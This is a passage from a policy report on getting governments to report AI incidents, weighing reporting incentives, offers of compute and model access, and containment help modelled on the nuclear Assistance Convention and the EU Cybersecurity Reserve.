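India is the only jurisdiction in the mapping that deliberately leaves out the fourth part of the test, the consequence. Its 2025 AI Governance Guidelines include plans for a national AI incident database to which firms can report without threat of a penalty. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India likewise recommended a tolerant, good-faith approach to reports from financial firms.

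The case for obliging firms to report incidents is that they hide mistakes they expect to be punished for. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) examined reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. Some systems are meant to help people learn from failures and others to hold firms responsible, but few do both well, because a firm will not volunteer a mistake to an agency that may fine it. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two aims. The US aviation regulator, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

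The conflict with the four-part test is smaller than it looks. A government can punish a firm for hiding an incident without punishing it for the incident itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting would cost a firm €10 million in lost business and €20 million in penalties for the underlying failure. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that someone exposes it, in which case it pays the same €30 million plus a fine for concealment. The firm gains by reporting only if

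*30 < 0.2 × (30 + fine for concealment)*

so the fine must exceed €120 million. If the government waives the €20 million for firms that report promptly, the left-hand side falls to 10, and a fine of just over €20 million is enough. At the EU's 3% ceiling, a firm would need a turnover of more than €4 billion to face the larger fine, but only about €670 million to face the smaller one.

The waiver lets some careless firms escape punishment, and it should not stop victims from claiming compensation. A government could limit it to near misses, where nobody has a claim. Abraham and colleagues propose legal protection or regulatory credit for firms that disclose near misses. The EU has taken a smaller step. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers,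 but the authority can still use the report to open an investigation.

India's database has the opposite weakness. It removes a deterrent to reporting but gives firms little incentive to report, particularly foreign providers with few staff in the country. It would probably work best alongside a narrow requirement to report the most serious incidents.

### Incidents with no provider to bind

All five EU provisions in the mapping apply to providers. They do little about an open-weight model that somebody runs on their own computers, because its developer will not know about the incident. The person running the model will know, but if they are using it to commit a crime, they will not tell the police, whatever the deadline.

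A rule can still reach others who come across the incident:

- A domestic firm or public body that uses the model legitimately can report its failures. The EU already has a duty of this kind for organisations that use high-risk systems, but *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that they must tell the provider before the authorities. It recommends telling both at once, which makes particular sense for open weights, since the developer cannot switch the model off.
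- A hosting company that runs open models for customers can report misuse that it finds in its records. A cloud company that only rents out computers can report unusual use or confirm who the customer was.
- A platform that carries the output can report it whatever model produced it. India's rule for intermediaries works in this way, so it covers a fake image from an open-weight model as well as one from a hosted service. It would not cover an attack on a hospital's network.
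- The victim can report the damage, usually under a cyber rule.

When someone uses an open-weight model to launch an attack from a private computer, only the victim is likely to have a duty to report it, and the report may not mention AI. A government cannot close that gap through legislation and would still need investigators.

Reports about open models would also be scattered. Ten firms might run the same altered model and each see one small failure. Schwab and colleagues found no rule in their sample that requires an authority to combine reports across firms and models, so under those rules nobody has the job of noticing that the ten failures share a cause. A national contact point could compare incoming reports at little expense, though a small country might receive too few to reveal the pattern unless it and several neighbours pooled their reports.

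## Compute and model access as inducements

A government that learns of an incident, from a firm or from its own investigators, still has to decide whether to warn other states. Computing power and access to advanced models are the obvious inducements, because non-frontier governments want both and companies in the frontier states control most of the supply.

### Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI

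*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines "benefit sharing" as efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits. States or firms can share the resources that go into AI, such as computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods. They can also give access to finished systems through an app, an API that lets other software use the model, or published weights. Or they can share the money AI earns, for instance by paying part of company profits into a global fund.

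Money is probably more useful to a recipient than computing power or model access, since it can buy either of them or something else. But it is hard to obtain. Only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, and companies have little reason to give profits away. A frontier state has more to gain from supplying computing power or models than from giving money, since both can win customers for its firms and goodwill for its government.

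Dennis and colleagues also suggest that states could make access to AI's benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement. One model is Atoms for Peace, an American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* cites the same programme as a warning, because it may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Justen proposes that the United States give allied governments monitored access to its best unreleased models in return for domestic steps to stop weaponised AI systems from spreading. Justen distinguishes benefit sharing, which largely preserves the balance of power, from power sharing, such as handing over a model's weights or a veto on its deployment.

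Neither work proposes offering access in exchange for incident reports, which would be harder. The United States could check whether an ally had passed a law against spreading dangerous models, and end access if the ally repealed it, but it cannot check whether an ally that has reported no incidents has had any. It would have to grant access after each report, or withdraw access from governments when someone else revealed incidents they had not reported.

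It is also unclear who would provide the compute and model access. Justen concedes that the gains from AI may go mainly to companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and that the US government could offer some of these benefits only by working closely with them. A company might not want to reward a government for publicising an incident involving the company's own model.

### How the benefits reach a government

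A donor can subsidise cloud hours by paying for time on chips in a commercial data centre and giving the recipient an account with a budget, which the donor can raise or cut at any time. The recipient can rent bare machines, which suit a skilled team that wants to train or alter models, or a platform with the tools already set up, which suits a ministry that wants to build an application.

If the inducement is chips delivered and installed, the recipient owns the hardware. The seller may need an export licence, and the recipient needs a building, electricity, cooling, networking equipment and staff before it can use the chips. This takes much longer than opening an account for remote access.

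Providers of hosted models usually charge by the token, a chunk of text that a model reads or writes. A donor can pay the bill, or the provider can lower the price for poorer countries. Priority access could mean higher usage limits or use of a model before its general release.

*Early access for defenders.* A developer gives selected organisations a powerful model before attackers can get anything similar, so that those organisations can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public for fear of misuse. According to The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, the company claimed that the model had found severe vulnerabilities, one of them nearly thirty years old, in every major operating system and web browser.

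Compute or model access can work as a reward for reporting only if the government values it, cannot easily get it elsewhere and could lose it. The giver also has to be able to afford it, and it should not make another incident more likely. The table gives a rough judgement of each form.

| Benefit | Value to a government | Available elsewhere | Can the giver withdraw it? | Cost to the giver | Added danger |
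|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised cloud hours | Moderate, if staff can use them | Yes, for money | At once | Moderate | Moderate, since the provider can look for misuse |
| Chips delivered and installed | High, if power and staff exist | Older chips, yes; the newest, with difficulty | Only future supplies | High | High, since outsiders can hardly see what they run |
| Ordinary access to hosted models | Low | Yes, for money or through open weights | At once | Low | Low |
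| Early access for defenders | High for cybersecurity | Not for some months | At once | Low in money | Depends on who receives it |

### Computing power

Governments want computing power partly because the same chips can train a model, adapt one to a local language or run a hospital's software. The United States and China control far more computing power than any other country.

How much a country gains depends on the resources it already has. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Dennis and colleagues point out that a large amount of one resource can be of little use without the others, so a government with few engineers might leave donated chips idle. Cloud hours remove the need to house and power the chips, but the government still needs people who can use them.

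Almost anyone can buy small amounts of computing power, so a grant of cloud hours is worth roughly what the hours would cost. But a country cannot get large numbers of the newest chips with money alone, because a few companies control important steps in making them, demand is very high, and the US government decides where many of them may go.

Cloud hours are also easier to withdraw than chips. A donor can close an account in minutes, but it cannot realistically collect chips from a data centre in another country. It can still refuse new licences, which gives it some leverage because installed chips lose value as better ones appear. Researchers have proposed building controls into chips to limit what they can be used for, but Dennis and colleagues say much more work is needed to establish whether this is feasible.

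At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each chip, giving a country 100 chips running all year would cost about $2.6 million, and 1,000 would cost about $26 million. The larger amount is about a quarter of the $100 million that the United States pledged in 2024 for AI capacity building and access across the developing world. Chips are also scarce, so giving away hours leaves fewer for paying customers and leading developers.

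Computers provided as an inducement could help cause another incident, since the people responsible for the one just reported may still be at large in the recipient country. Cloud providers could reduce this risk by checking what kind of work their customers are doing. Dennis and colleagues also list audits and reporting requirements as possible conditions on shared resources. These conditions would give the donor some view of incidents on the computers it paid for, even if the government did not report them, but would not cover incidents elsewhere in the country.

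### Model access

Ordinary access to a hosted model is a weak reward for a government because it is too cheap to justify the risk of angering a trade partner. In early 2025, it cost $18 to send a million tokens to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's leading models, and receive a million back. A ministry that used a thousand times as much would have paid $18,000.

Lower local prices for AI subscriptions could make a real difference to households in low-income countries, where a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT costs at least 20% of average annual income. But customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get the lower price, and Dennis and colleagues think leading developers may already be selling at a loss to attract users. They note that no leading developer had introduced regional prices by the time of their report.

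Governments have more reason to want model access that they cannot buy. On 7 July 2026 Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that cutting-edge models helped with specific tasks such as advanced research and cybersecurity, but that these tasks made up a small proportion of demand and that capable models were already available for most uses. If other governments agree, the most attractive offer is early access for the people who defend hospitals, banks and power grids.

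Providers can adjust model access finely. Justen suggests that Washington could share models one to three generations behind the best, add filters that block dangerous answers, limit the speed or the number of copies running at once, and choose how closely to monitor use. A donor could offer slightly better access for a minor warning and much better access for a serious one, which is hard to do with a shipment of chips.

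#### Access that can be cut off

A donor can also use model access as a penalty, because access is easy to withdraw. It could grant a government access in advance and withdraw it if others discovered that the government had concealed an incident. This raises *s*, the loss from exposure, instead of *b*, the reward for reporting. In the earlier example, a government with a 0.1 chance of exposure needed a reward worth more than 55. If it would also lose access worth 200, its loss from exposure rises from 150 to 350, and the reward need only exceed 35. If the chance of exposure is 0.3, the threat of this larger loss is enough without a reward.

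The threat does little where exposure is unlikely, as with open-weight models on private computers.

Offering model access in return for incident reports also fails if the reporting state expects to lose the access anyway. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company switched the models off for everyone. It believed the US government had learned of a way to bypass a safeguard and use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. It objected that other public models could already do the same.

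Before the order, American controls had focused on chips and the tools for making AI, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. No foreign government had provoked the order, and none could have avoided it through good behaviour. Singapore responded by planning to use several providers. A country that does so loses less if one provider cuts it off, so the threat of withdrawal is weaker.

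#### Cost and danger

Giving one more small government access adds little to a provider's costs. The bigger obstacle is strategic, since a developer may not want outsiders to see its best systems early, and security officials may object to sharing them at all. With ordinary hosted access, the provider can filter answers, keep logs and close accounts. Access for cyber defenders is riskier because finding a weakness to repair it takes much the same ability as finding one to exploit it. Access given as a reward could cause an incident if a vetted ministry had a dishonest employee or a poorly protected account.

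Running models in the recipient's country would also add a risk of weight theft. Anthropic's co-founder Benjamin Mann said in October that the company was working to bring its frontier models "on soil" in Singapore, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. If that means hosting them in data centres there, copies of the weights would be in more places that thieves could attack.

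### What a government can get without reporting

The exchange depends on donors offering something worth more to the government than what it loses by reporting, and on the government being able to get it only by reporting. Cheap models and competing suppliers weaken both conditions. The conditional benefit *b* is the value of the donor's offer minus the value of what the government could have had without reporting. In the earlier case where exposure was fairly likely, *b* had to exceed 25. Suppose a donor offers chips that the government values at 60. If another supplier would provide chips worth 45 without requiring reports, *b* is only 15 and the government does not report. If the other supplier's offer is worth 20, *b* is 40 and the government reports.

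Open-weight models reduce the value of model access as an inducement. By early 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, and no foreign government can take those copies back. If open models still trail the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, access to a leading model gives a head start of at most 22 months. Open models also make computing power more useful, since running them requires it. A country that can download a good model for free but has too few chips to serve its schools and hospitals might prefer cloud computing time to any amount of access to a closed model.

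Rivalry between the United States and China creates a similar problem. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China named shared benefits as a basic principle and promised poorer countries access to Chinese products and help with AI infrastructure. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. Both governments want markets and allies, so each has a reason to supply a country whether or not it reports incidents. If only the United States required reports, some governments would take the Chinese offer. The condition would be more effective if both countries imposed it, but their talks so far have been about incidents between themselves.

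Companies can also undercut a reporting condition, because one that applied only to official aid would leave out most of the money. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, whereas between January 2020 and September 2023 the US export credit agency authorised nearly $8 million to help other countries buy American AI technology.

#### What remains scarce

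The best models and the newest chips are still hard to get. As of June 2026, Anthropic was discussing Mythos Preview with a handful of organisations in India but had not given them access. Exporting the newest American chips requires US government permission. These controls also restrict China's supply, so China is probably less able to match an offer of chips than an offer of models.

Some governments also lack access to ordinary commercial services. In January 2025, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela. Access would be worth more to these states than to one that can already subscribe, but American officials would be reluctant to give it to most of them, and these states can already obtain open-weight models.

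Singapore's statement that cutting-edge models meet only a small share of demand is some evidence against the scarcity argument. But the ministry was answering a question about the June order, less than a month after the order, and had good reason to reassure parliament. It also named cybersecurity as one of the exceptions, and a government that has just found an AI-assisted intrusion would want the most capable help in that field.

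Early access for defenders therefore looks like the most promising of the four rewards. It is scarce, inexpensive to provide and easy to end, and a government can use it to protect systems like the one that was attacked. Its value declines as open models catch up, so the provider has to renew it with each new generation of models. Large chip allocations are worth more to many recipients, but they cost much more, and the provider can no longer track the chips after delivery.

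### Offers made in 2025 and 2026

None of the major offers made public in these two years appears to require a government to warn other states about AI incidents. The closest condition is on chip exports. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi company, of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, provided that both met security and reporting requirements. Those requirements apply to companies and are meant to protect the chips, but they show that Washington can attach a duty to report to something buyers badly want. A future licence could also require the buyer's government to report AI incidents.

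Developers have also made offers. In May 2026, OpenAI committed more than S$300 million (about US$235 million) to Singapore for an applied AI laboratory, training and wider access to AI, according to an MDDI announcement. Australia's agreement with Anthropic is non-binding and does not commit either side to investment or purchases, according to w.media's *Australia signs AI MoU with Anthropic, flags data centre investment*. South Korea's agreement with Anthropic covers testing models in Korean and sharing information about cyber threats, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*. Sharing threat information comes closest to incident reporting, but this arrangement is between one company and one government.

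#### Anthropic's agreement with Singapore

On 13 October 2026 Anthropic and Singapore's digital ministry signed a memorandum that covers incident response. The company plans technical exchanges with Singapore's safety institutions on incident response, model evaluation and testing standards, and will share research, data and policy expertise, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*. The two sides will also look at ways to train public officials and help small businesses adopt AI.

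Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models, as Michael Sellitto, who leads Anthropic's policy work in the region, confirmed at the launch of the company's office there. He also said Anthropic would tell governments about incidents of concern "as quickly as we responsibly can", a commitment with no deadline. Singaporean organisations can apply to Anthropic's cyber verification programme to test their own systems with its latest released models. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, and is working to extend it to selected government agencies in Singapore. Entry to both depends on the type of organisation and its intended use of the model, regardless of whether its government shares warnings.

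In these arrangements, developers give incident information to the state. Singapore has asked for more of it but does not require developers to provide access to their models. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament in October that a rigid requirement could lead companies to cooperate less, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S’pore government agencies*. The government has taken this cautious position despite its unusually good connections. Singapore ranks second among 121 countries in use of Claude relative to population, and its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*.

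If Singapore cannot get early access through ordinary commercial ties, early access is still scarce enough to serve as a reward. But Anthropic's refusal suggests that developers would be reluctant to give it away. They tend to sign agreements where they have markets. Anthropic has offices in Tokyo, Bengaluru, Sydney, Seoul and Singapore, and no current plans for a similar office elsewhere in South-East Asia. A scheme to obtain warnings would also have to reach countries where the company has few customers, and frontier governments would probably have to pay or persuade developers to take part.

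Singapore has since suggested that governments share incident reports. On 28 October its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told an online meeting of leaders that interested countries could start a small pilot, first agreeing on categories of incident and what information to share, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He wanted it to include near misses that fall outside existing reporting rules, and said countries could learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. If only members saw the reports, countries would have an inducement to join, but a member that never reported anything would learn as much as one that did.

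## Help with containment as an inducement

Help with containment is useful only while an incident is still causing harm or could spread, whereas governments want chips and model access whether or not anything has gone wrong. Outsiders cannot give much of this help until somebody tells them what is happening and where. An offer of help therefore does not need to require a report first, because a government has to describe the incident to ask for help, and whoever receives the request learns of the incident.

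In the decision rule, *h* is the harm that a government avoids through outside help with containment. It shrinks as the incident continues. When OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare breach, 83 days had passed, so there was a weakness to repair but no running agent to stop. A near miss also leaves nothing to contain, so an offer of help gives a government little reason to report one. The offer suits harm that lasts for days or weeks, such as the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected.

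Offering containment help also requires people who can respond to incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns against assuming that a duty to report creates the ability to respond. An international office that only collected reports could not help states contain incidents.

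### Who can stop an incident

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead the response to an AI incident, with help from outside specialists and, in serious cases, government agencies. That describes an incident inside a leading company, but when one occurs in a non-frontier state, the people who can act may be spread over several countries. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, notes that a model built in one country can run on computers in a second and cause harm in a third.

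The table sets out the main steps and who controls them.

| Kind of incident | Model provider or developer | Cloud and hosting firms | Software maintainers | Local government | What nobody can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Close accounts, block the behaviour, stop the agent or withdraw the model | Shut down servers that the attacker rents | Repair the weakness that the attacker used | Disconnect affected systems, change passwords, restore data | The theft of data |
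| Fine-tuned model | Stop running the altered model, if it is on the provider's service | Stop running it for the firm that altered it | Repair any weakness it exploited | Order a domestic firm to withdraw it and tell its customers | The spread of copies, if the firm shared the weights |
| Open-weight model | Warn users and publish advice | Delete the file, stop running the model for customers, close rented machines | Repair the weakness that the attacker used | Disconnect affected systems, seize equipment, arrest the operator | The release of the weights |

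#### Hosted models

The provider of a hosted model can stop it faster than anyone else, and is sometimes the only one who can. To find the right account among millions, it may need the affected government's help, such as the time of the attack and the addresses it came from. But closing the account does not remove an intruder who has already stolen passwords or installed other software on a hospital's network. The attacker can also open a new account or switch to another company's model. Local staff have to clean the network, and if they lack the skills, a foreign response team could be more useful to them than the provider.

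#### Fine-tuned models

A government can order a domestic firm to stop running the altered model, but it is harder to find out what else needs to be stopped. The Future Society reports that investigators often cannot tell which system was involved, how it was modified, or where else it is in use. Confidentiality clauses usually prevent the companies involved from seeing one another's data, so each can claim that the fault lies elsewhere. Cloud companies could identify other customers who run the altered model. If some of those customers are abroad, containment requires help from other governments, and a request for their help also warns the states that most need to know.

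#### Open-weight models

Published weights cannot be recalled, even with foreign help. Özcan and colleagues note that misuse can begin almost immediately after a release. Many people may therefore hold copies by the time a government asks for help.

Outsiders can still make a particular attack harder to continue. Hugging Face, for example, could have refused requests from the LAMEHUG malware, cutting it off from the model it used. The attackers could then have moved to another host or to their own computers, but that would have taken time and perhaps left more evidence. If the model already runs on private computers, outside help consists mainly of forensic work, police cooperation and repairs to the systems under attack.

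Gomez and colleagues assess whether damage is irreversible in each of four layers: containment, regaining control, restoring technical systems and restoring society. When an incident involves an open-weight model, foreign specialists can help most with restoring technical systems. They can sometimes help contain one attacker, but they cannot regain control of the model.

### Schemes that already exist

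Two schemes for helping governments in an emergency have detailed, published terms. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency was adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve pays private companies to help governments recover from serious cyber incidents.

| Term | Assistance Convention | EU Cybersecurity Reserve |
|---|---|---|
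| Who may ask | Any state that has joined the treaty | EU members and institutions, and associated countries that the EU has authorised |
| Whether anyone has to help | No, but a state that receives a request must answer promptly | The EU assesses each request and must answer its members within 48 hours |
| Who learns of the request | The state that receives it, and the nuclear agency if the request goes through it | The network of national response teams if a member asks; the Council of the EU if another country asks |
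| Who pays | The requesting state, unless the helper waives the cost | The EU |

#### The Assistance Convention

The treaty does not require any state to send help. Under Article 2, a state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, then tell the requesting state. *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, a summary by the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the arrangement the same way. The agency has a firmer duty to provide the resources it has set aside for the purpose and to pass the request to states that might have more. States must also tell the agency in advance which experts and equipment they could make available.

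Other terms, in the text that appears as the Centre for International Law's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), protect each side from the other:

- The requesting state directs the work on its own territory, and either side can ask to end it at any time.
- Both sides keep confidential information secret and use it only for the agreed assistance. The helpers also try to consult the requesting state before they tell the public about their work.
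- The requesting state gives helpers immunity from arrest and lawsuits for what they do on duty. It also handles claims by third parties, except in cases of wilful misconduct.
- A helper that is deciding whether to charge has to consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities.

The last term would be easy to apply in countries without leading AI developers. The rules on immunity and lawsuits might not be, since a team repairing a hospital's network could also break it, and the government may want compensation. Reluctant states can opt out of most of these duties when they join the treaty.

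A state requesting help must specify what kind it needs and, where practicable, give the helper enough detail to judge whether it can help. But the requesting state can send its request to a single state, and Article 2 of the treaty does not require either of them to tell others, so the request may warn only one government.

#### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The Cyber Solidarity Act, the 2025 regulation that created the Reserve, is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The EU pays approved security companies in advance to be available. When a government asks for help, the EU weighs the severity of the incident, the importance of the organisation affected, the risk that the incident will spread to other countries, and what the government has already done about it. If requests from an EU member and a non-member rank equally, the member goes first.

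The obligation to inform others is the Reserve's most useful feature for this purpose. An EU government that asks for help must tell the network of national response teams. Within two months of the help ending, it must send a summary of the results and lessons to that network, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. If a country outside the EU asks, the Commission immediately informs the Council, which represents the member governments, and later passes on that country's summary.

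Cost is not a serious obstacle. GIT Sicherheit (2025) reports a budget of €36 million over three years, or €12 million a year. That is roughly half the cost of 1,000 chips for a year at the price assumed earlier. According to ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, governments can convert services not needed for emergencies into preparedness work where the contract allows it.

Access is much narrower than under the nuclear treaty. A country outside the EU must first join the Digital Europe Programme, an EU technology funding scheme, under an agreement that covers the Reserve, and then describe its cyber defences to the Commission. The Council can authorise help for at most a year at a time, and can withdraw authorisation that no longer fits EU policy towards the country. Moldova was the first to qualify, in July 2025, and ENISA's *Is any non-EU country eligible to receive support* says the Reserve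 first deployed there that September. *EU Security Experts to Support Ukrainian Orgs in Case of Cyber-Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ukraine followed in June 2026. Both countries face Russian cyberattacks and want to join the EU, so their experience is weak evidence of how Kenya or Chile would behave.

It is also unclear from the public record whether the Reserve has led governments to share more. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine* that ENISA declined to give details of services or users. The Commission must evaluate the scheme by February 2027, including how many governments used it and how quickly help arrived. That could provide the first useful evidence of demand for it.

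The broader EU Civil Protection Mechanism, which sends help after disasters, shows that governments ask for help when access is easy. Any country can make a request, and the European Commission counts more than 830 activations since 2001. But a government cannot hide an earthquake, and few people blame it for one, so governments may be less willing to ask for help with an AI incident.

#### Help between national teams

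Governments also lend each other specialists. The Cyber Solidarity Act offers grants to EU members that give technical assistance to another member after a serious incident. The EU's Cyber Rapid Response Teams pool experts from several countries for similar work. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence describes a mission in which experts from eight countries went to Chisinau, Moldova, tested government services for weaknesses and monitored cyber threats during an election.

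That mission was mainly preventive, so it did not depend on Moldova reporting an incident. The visitors studied the government's systems and tried to break into them, which is what direct help involves. Foreign experts who have done this before an incident will be quicker to help during one, and will know enough to suspect trouble that the government has not mentioned.

#### A scheme for AI incidents

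As of November 2026, governments appear to have no standing scheme for requesting other states' help with AI incidents specifically. Just Security published a proposal in 2026 for a permanent Rapid Response Network among national AI safety institutes, on the grounds that this would be faster than creating a new international agency. Chatham House suggests that the UN's digital office could prepare protocols for cross-border AI incidents. The Future Society's experts mostly favoured shared infrastructure between countries, though some doubted that states with different risk tolerances and capacities could agree on it.

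Since March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have had an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. They may use this information to improve their incident response plans. The Forum says it is exploring ways to share information with governments, but for now non-frontier governments cannot use the agreement to ask for help.

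The Reserve already covers some AI incidents because its definition of an incident depends on the damage to computer systems, whatever the cause. An AI agent's break-in to a power company's network could qualify, but a flood of deepfakes probably would not. The regulation requires the companies to be competent, experienced and trustworthy, but does not specifically require AI expertise. A team from the Reserve might restore the power company's network without being able to tell whether an AI agent had attacked it.

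The Future Society's experts also thought that much AI response capacity exists only on paper, because organisations rarely test their plans. A promise of help is less valuable to a government facing an incident if that help has never been tested.

### Private requests

A government might ask for containment help quietly and solve its own problem without warning other states. If the incident involves a hosted model, it can write to the provider, which may close the account involved within hours. For other incidents, it could ask a friendly intelligence agency or hire a security company.

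The availability of private help weakens the inducement because only the additional help that comes with a general warning counts towards *h*. In the earlier example where exposure was fairly likely, outside help prevented 30 units of harm, and the conditional benefit had to exceed 25. If private help prevents 20 of those 30 units, a general warning prevents only 10 more, and the conditional benefit must exceed 45.

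But asking privately also tells the provider about the incident, which could make exposure more likely. Suppose it raises the chance of exposure from 0.3 to 0.4. Staying quiet then carries an expected cost of 60 instead of 45, and the benefit need only exceed 30. If the chance rose above about 0.43, the government would do better to ask nobody, and the required benefit would return to 25. Private requests are therefore more attractive when the provider is discreet, and governments may handle the incident alone if they fear it will talk.

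The best reply is to choose who receives the information. The Reserve sends a member's request to other response teams without announcing it publicly, which spares the government some of the embarrassment and lost trade that make up *r*. Its rules also limit how recipients use the information. When ENISA reviews a major incident, the affected government can ask it to anonymize the data, and the review must omit details of unpatched vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. An AI scheme could similarly share the attack method and the model involved while withholding the victim's name.

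A rule that ties help to reporting covers only help given through the scheme. Governments can still ask OpenAI or Alibaba for help directly, so the scheme has to offer something the provider cannot, such as specialists to clean the network or access to several providers at once. Private requests to providers are a smaller problem in open-weight incidents because no provider can end the incident. A government that asks another state for help has at least informed that state, though that state may not share the information.

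### Access to a government's systems

A government may fear a foreign response team more than the incident, because a team that examines its servers can see how well the government protects them, what it stores there and perhaps whom it spies on. The frontier states have much of the expertise, and a government that distrusts both Washington and Beijing would hesitate to admit specialists from either.

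Much of the help in the table requires no such access, however. A provider can close an account, a repository can delete a file, and a software maintainer can release a fix from abroad. They need a description of the attack, samples of the malicious software or the addresses it used, which governments can usually share without opening their networks. The help that does require access is mostly forensic work and recovery, and outsiders can still advise on these while local staff operate the machines.

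The terms of the help can also reassure a government. The nuclear treaty leaves the requesting state in charge and lets it end the assistance. The Reserve uses companies with approved security arrangements, so the helpers need not be another state's officials. An AI scheme could let governments approve helpers in advance, including firms from countries they trust.

Moldova admitted experts from eight countries, which is evidence that a government will sometimes accept intrusive help. But the circumstances were favourable, because Moldova hopes to join the EU and the experts came from EU members. A government without such allies might refuse the same mission. An AI scheme would probably attract more of these governments if they could ask for remote help alone, without first describing all their defences, as associated countries must do for the Reserve.

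### Help that would come anyway

Like WHO in the signalling game, other states cannot credibly threaten to withhold help, because they also gain from stopping an incident. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2026) gives this reason for renewing Moldova's access to the Reserve, saying that strengthening neighbouring countries helps to protect the Union because cyberattacks often spread. The Reserve's criteria also count the risk of spillover in favour of a request. A threat to withhold help would therefore be least credible in the incidents that endanger other countries most.

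An offer of help with containment can induce a government to report an incident even without a threat to withhold help if it doesn't, because a foreign team cannot clean a network it doesn't know has a problem. The offer stops being an incentive only when somebody else has already noticed the incident, since the government could then get the same help without reporting it. In that case, the report is usually less valuable too.

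The objection is therefore strongest for hosted models. A provider that finds misuse in its logs will normally stop it in its own interest, which helps the affected country even if its government says nothing. That government gains from reporting only if it needs help cleaning up its own systems. When an open-weight model runs on private computers, other states are less likely to discover the incident on their own. If they do, they could publish a general fix to protect themselves, and the silent government could use it, but no one would send specialists to its hospitals until it asked.

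Helpers can also limit their own freedom to act. The EU may use the Reserve for a non-member only while a Council authorisation is in force, even if an incident there threatens the Union. A country that has not joined cannot count on being able to join during an attack, although individual EU states could still choose to help it. This gives governments a reason to join beforehand but no extra reason to report incidents afterwards, because renewal does not depend on whether a country has warned others about them.

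## Making the offer reliable without rewarding incidents

A government that reports an AI incident in return for computing power has to trust the donor to deliver it afterwards. Countries that share dangerous pathogens face the same problem, and members of the World Health Organization have spent more than a year trying to solve it.

### The dispute over pathogens and vaccines

The World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 without its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Governments cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. They had hoped to finish it in May 2026, but *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the Assembly instead extended the talks for up to a year. After a further round in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave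 May 2027 as the new target.

Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In return, they would get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that manufacturers develop from them. Negotiators disagree about when manufacturers should commit and whether they may stay anonymous.

Developing countries want every user to sign a binding, standard contract before receiving a pathogen sample or sequence. Benefit-sharing was voluntary during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they do not want to rely on goodwill again. The African Group objects to leaving contracts until a product exists, because by then the manufacturer has its patents and less reason to agree. Namibia warned against a text under which countries "shall" share pathogens but benefits are provided only "where available".

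Developed countries are reluctant to require a contract at that point, and Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that they also want anonymous access to sequences. A sequence is a data file, so a company could download it without giving its name, and it would be hard to show later that the company's vaccine depended on that sequence. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan write for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and only briefly give the developed countries' reasons. Norway, for example, wants to keep a strong environment for research. Contracts and registration would also add a step for scientists early in an outbreak.

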